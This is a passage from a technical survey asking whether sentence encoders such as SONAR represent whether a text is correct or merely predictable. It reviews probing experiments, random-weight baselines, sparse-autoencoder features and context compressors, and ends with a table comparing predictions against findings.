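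Even where training helped, the encoder may not have learned to represent whether words fit together. An autoencoder has to preserve word order to rebuild the sentence, whereas averaged word vectors contain no information about order, and the untrained last-state LSTM apparently preserved little of it in a form the probe could use. The probe was a small neural network rather than a linear classifier, so it could itself learn which orders are unusual. A classifier that only counted pairs of words reached 63.8 percent on swapped words, slightly more than the trained last-state LSTM.

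Objectives that depend directly on grammar did better on this test. In all three designs, encoders trained to write out a sentence's grammatical structure scored higher on swapped words than the autoencoders did, with scores of 78.6 to 83.6 percent.

These tests measure whether a sentence is anomalous, so they are most relevant to the view that codes represent predictability. None of them involves a problem and an answer. The autoencoders learned from about two million intact sentences, so training never rewarded them for marking anomalous ones. Any sensitivity to tampering must be a by-product of how they encode normal sentences.

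Later work confirmed that random encoders compete well with trained ones. *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) compared several kinds of random encoder with two well-known trained encoders on ten standard tasks, such as classifying sentiment or judging whether one sentence follows from another. The best random design averaged only 1.7 points below InferSent, which was trained on labeled sentence pairs, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train.

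Wieting and Kiela attribute most of the performance to good word vectors. They also point out that a linear classifier can separate classes more easily when a random network spreads the data over more dimensions. A fair baseline should therefore have as many dimensions as the trained code, which is 1,024 for SONAR.

They also noticed that the original version of InferSent included padding symbols, the fillers that bring sentences to the same length, in its max pooling. With the same word vectors and corrected padding, accuracy on product reviews was 83.4 percent instead of 86.3. InferSent is an earlier max-pooled LSTM by Conneau and others, so anyone repeating the 2018 tests should check whether padding contributed to the puzzling scores on intruding words.

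Probe accuracy can also hide the effect of training an encoder. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the codes. Labels that a probe can learn from a few examples take fewer bits than labels that require many, even if the probes end up equally accurate. By this measure, trained and random encoders differed greatly on tasks where random ones had seemed surprisingly good. For SONAR, the most informative comparison would apply this measure to SONAR, the NLLB encoder it started from, and an encoder with random weights.

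### Features inside SONAR's codes

Unlike a probe, which looks for a property chosen in advance, a sparse autoencoder can find properties that nobody thought to look for. It is a second autoencoder, trained on the codes, that describes each code as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Pochinkov and Darmawan trained one on SONAR with 131,072 features, of which an average of about 64 are active per sentence. If SONAR consistently marked wrong answers, one of these features might respond to them.

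To label the features in *SONAR SAEs*, Pochinkov and Darmawan gave a language model the ten sentences that activated each feature most and had it write a short description, such as "sentences that include a lexical item referring to a cat". They then gave the same model four strongly activating sentences and eight random ones and had it identify which matched the description. They caution that a high score shows self-consistency, not independent confirmation of what the feature means.

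This procedure would probably miss a feature for wrong sums. Suppose a feature responds to "37 + 45 = 83" but not to "37 + 45 = 82", and the language model describes it as "sentences containing an addition". The description would still get a perfect score, because the eight random sentences would rarely contain a sum. Finding such a feature would require encoding matched pairs of right and wrong answers and looking for features that are active for only one answer in a pair.

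An untrained network is an essential control here too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that features were about as interpretable in transformers with random weights as in trained ones. A convincing label is therefore not enough to show that a feature came from training.

### Context compressors

Context compressors turn long passages into a few vectors that a language model can use in place of the text. Some, such as the in-context autoencoder of Ge and colleagues, are trained partly to reconstruct the text. Researchers have probed these systems to study related questions, but apparently not to test whether the vectors encode whether a stored answer is correct.

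In the closest study, *Detecting Overflow in Compressed Token Representations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Belikova, Rozhevskii and colleagues examined xRAG, which condenses a passage into a single vector but isn't trained by reconstruction. They selected questions that the language model answered correctly with the full passage, then trained probes to predict when it would fail with the compressed one. Probes that read only the passage's vector scored 0.65 to 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding a vector for the question raised the scores to between 0.70 and 0.73.

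The improvement makes sense because the same compressed passage can be sufficient for one question and not for another. Sufficiency depends on both the passage and the question, just as correctness depends on both the question and the answer. But these probes predict whether a model will make a mistake, not whether the text that the vector represents contains one.

Li and colleagues used ordinary embedding models to test whether a given claim belongs to a given sentence. A model that read both texts together was right 92.8 percent of the time, but the similarity between two separately computed codes wasn't enough to determine whether the claim belonged. Each code could describe its own text well without showing how the two texts were related, much as a code could store a problem and its answer without encoding whether the answer is correct.

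A compressor may also lose the details that determine whether an answer is right. *Can Reasoning Path still be Effective as Input?* (2025) presents texts decoded from compressed solutions to math problems. In one example, the text kept the order of the steps (working out a fraction, adding up a total, and calculating the remainder) but changed the numbers and objects. If the numbers are missing from the compressed solution, a probe could tell whether the original was correct only if the encoder had already computed this and stored the result.

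*Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) uses a method that could help distinguish these cases. It freezes several compressors and trains a decoder from random weights to rebuild passages from their vectors. All the compressors therefore use the same decoder, and none benefits from a large language model's existing knowledge. Applying the method separately to right and wrong sums could show whether the digits of wrong answers survive compression as well as those of right ones.

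### Predictions and findings

The table compares the results with each view's predictions. The final row describes the test that would best distinguish a code for correctness from a code for predictability. That test still has to be run on a text autoencoder.

| Test | If the loss rewards the relation | If separate contents suffice | If only predictability matters | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
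| Shuffled sentences | Readable if the network has learned grammar | Readable only because of surface cues or other training goals | Readable, because shuffled sentences are improbable | 93% accuracy, without an untrained baseline |
| Sums with random wrong answers | Readable where the network can do the arithmetic | Not readable once size is no longer a cue | Readable where the network can predict the answer | 76% for addition, possibly due to size; below chance for subtraction and multiplication |
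| Failing programs | Readable even if valid and failing programs share all their tokens | Readable only through telltale strings | Readable if failing programs are unusual | 96%, with telltale strings as a likely cue |
| Illegal chess moves | Readable after one illegal move, if the encoder can follow the game | Readable only through surface cues | More readable with each unusual move | Weak, rising with the number of illegal moves; state of the board not readable |
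| Tampered sentences, autoencoder against random weights | Training helps if the encoder learns how words depend on each other | Training helps only by preserving words and their order | Training helps if it makes normal sentences more predictable | Gains of 10 to 13 points, 0 to 3 points or mixed results, depending on the design |
| Right answers against common mistakes | The code marks right answers | The code marks neither | The code marks common mistakes as expected | No result yet |
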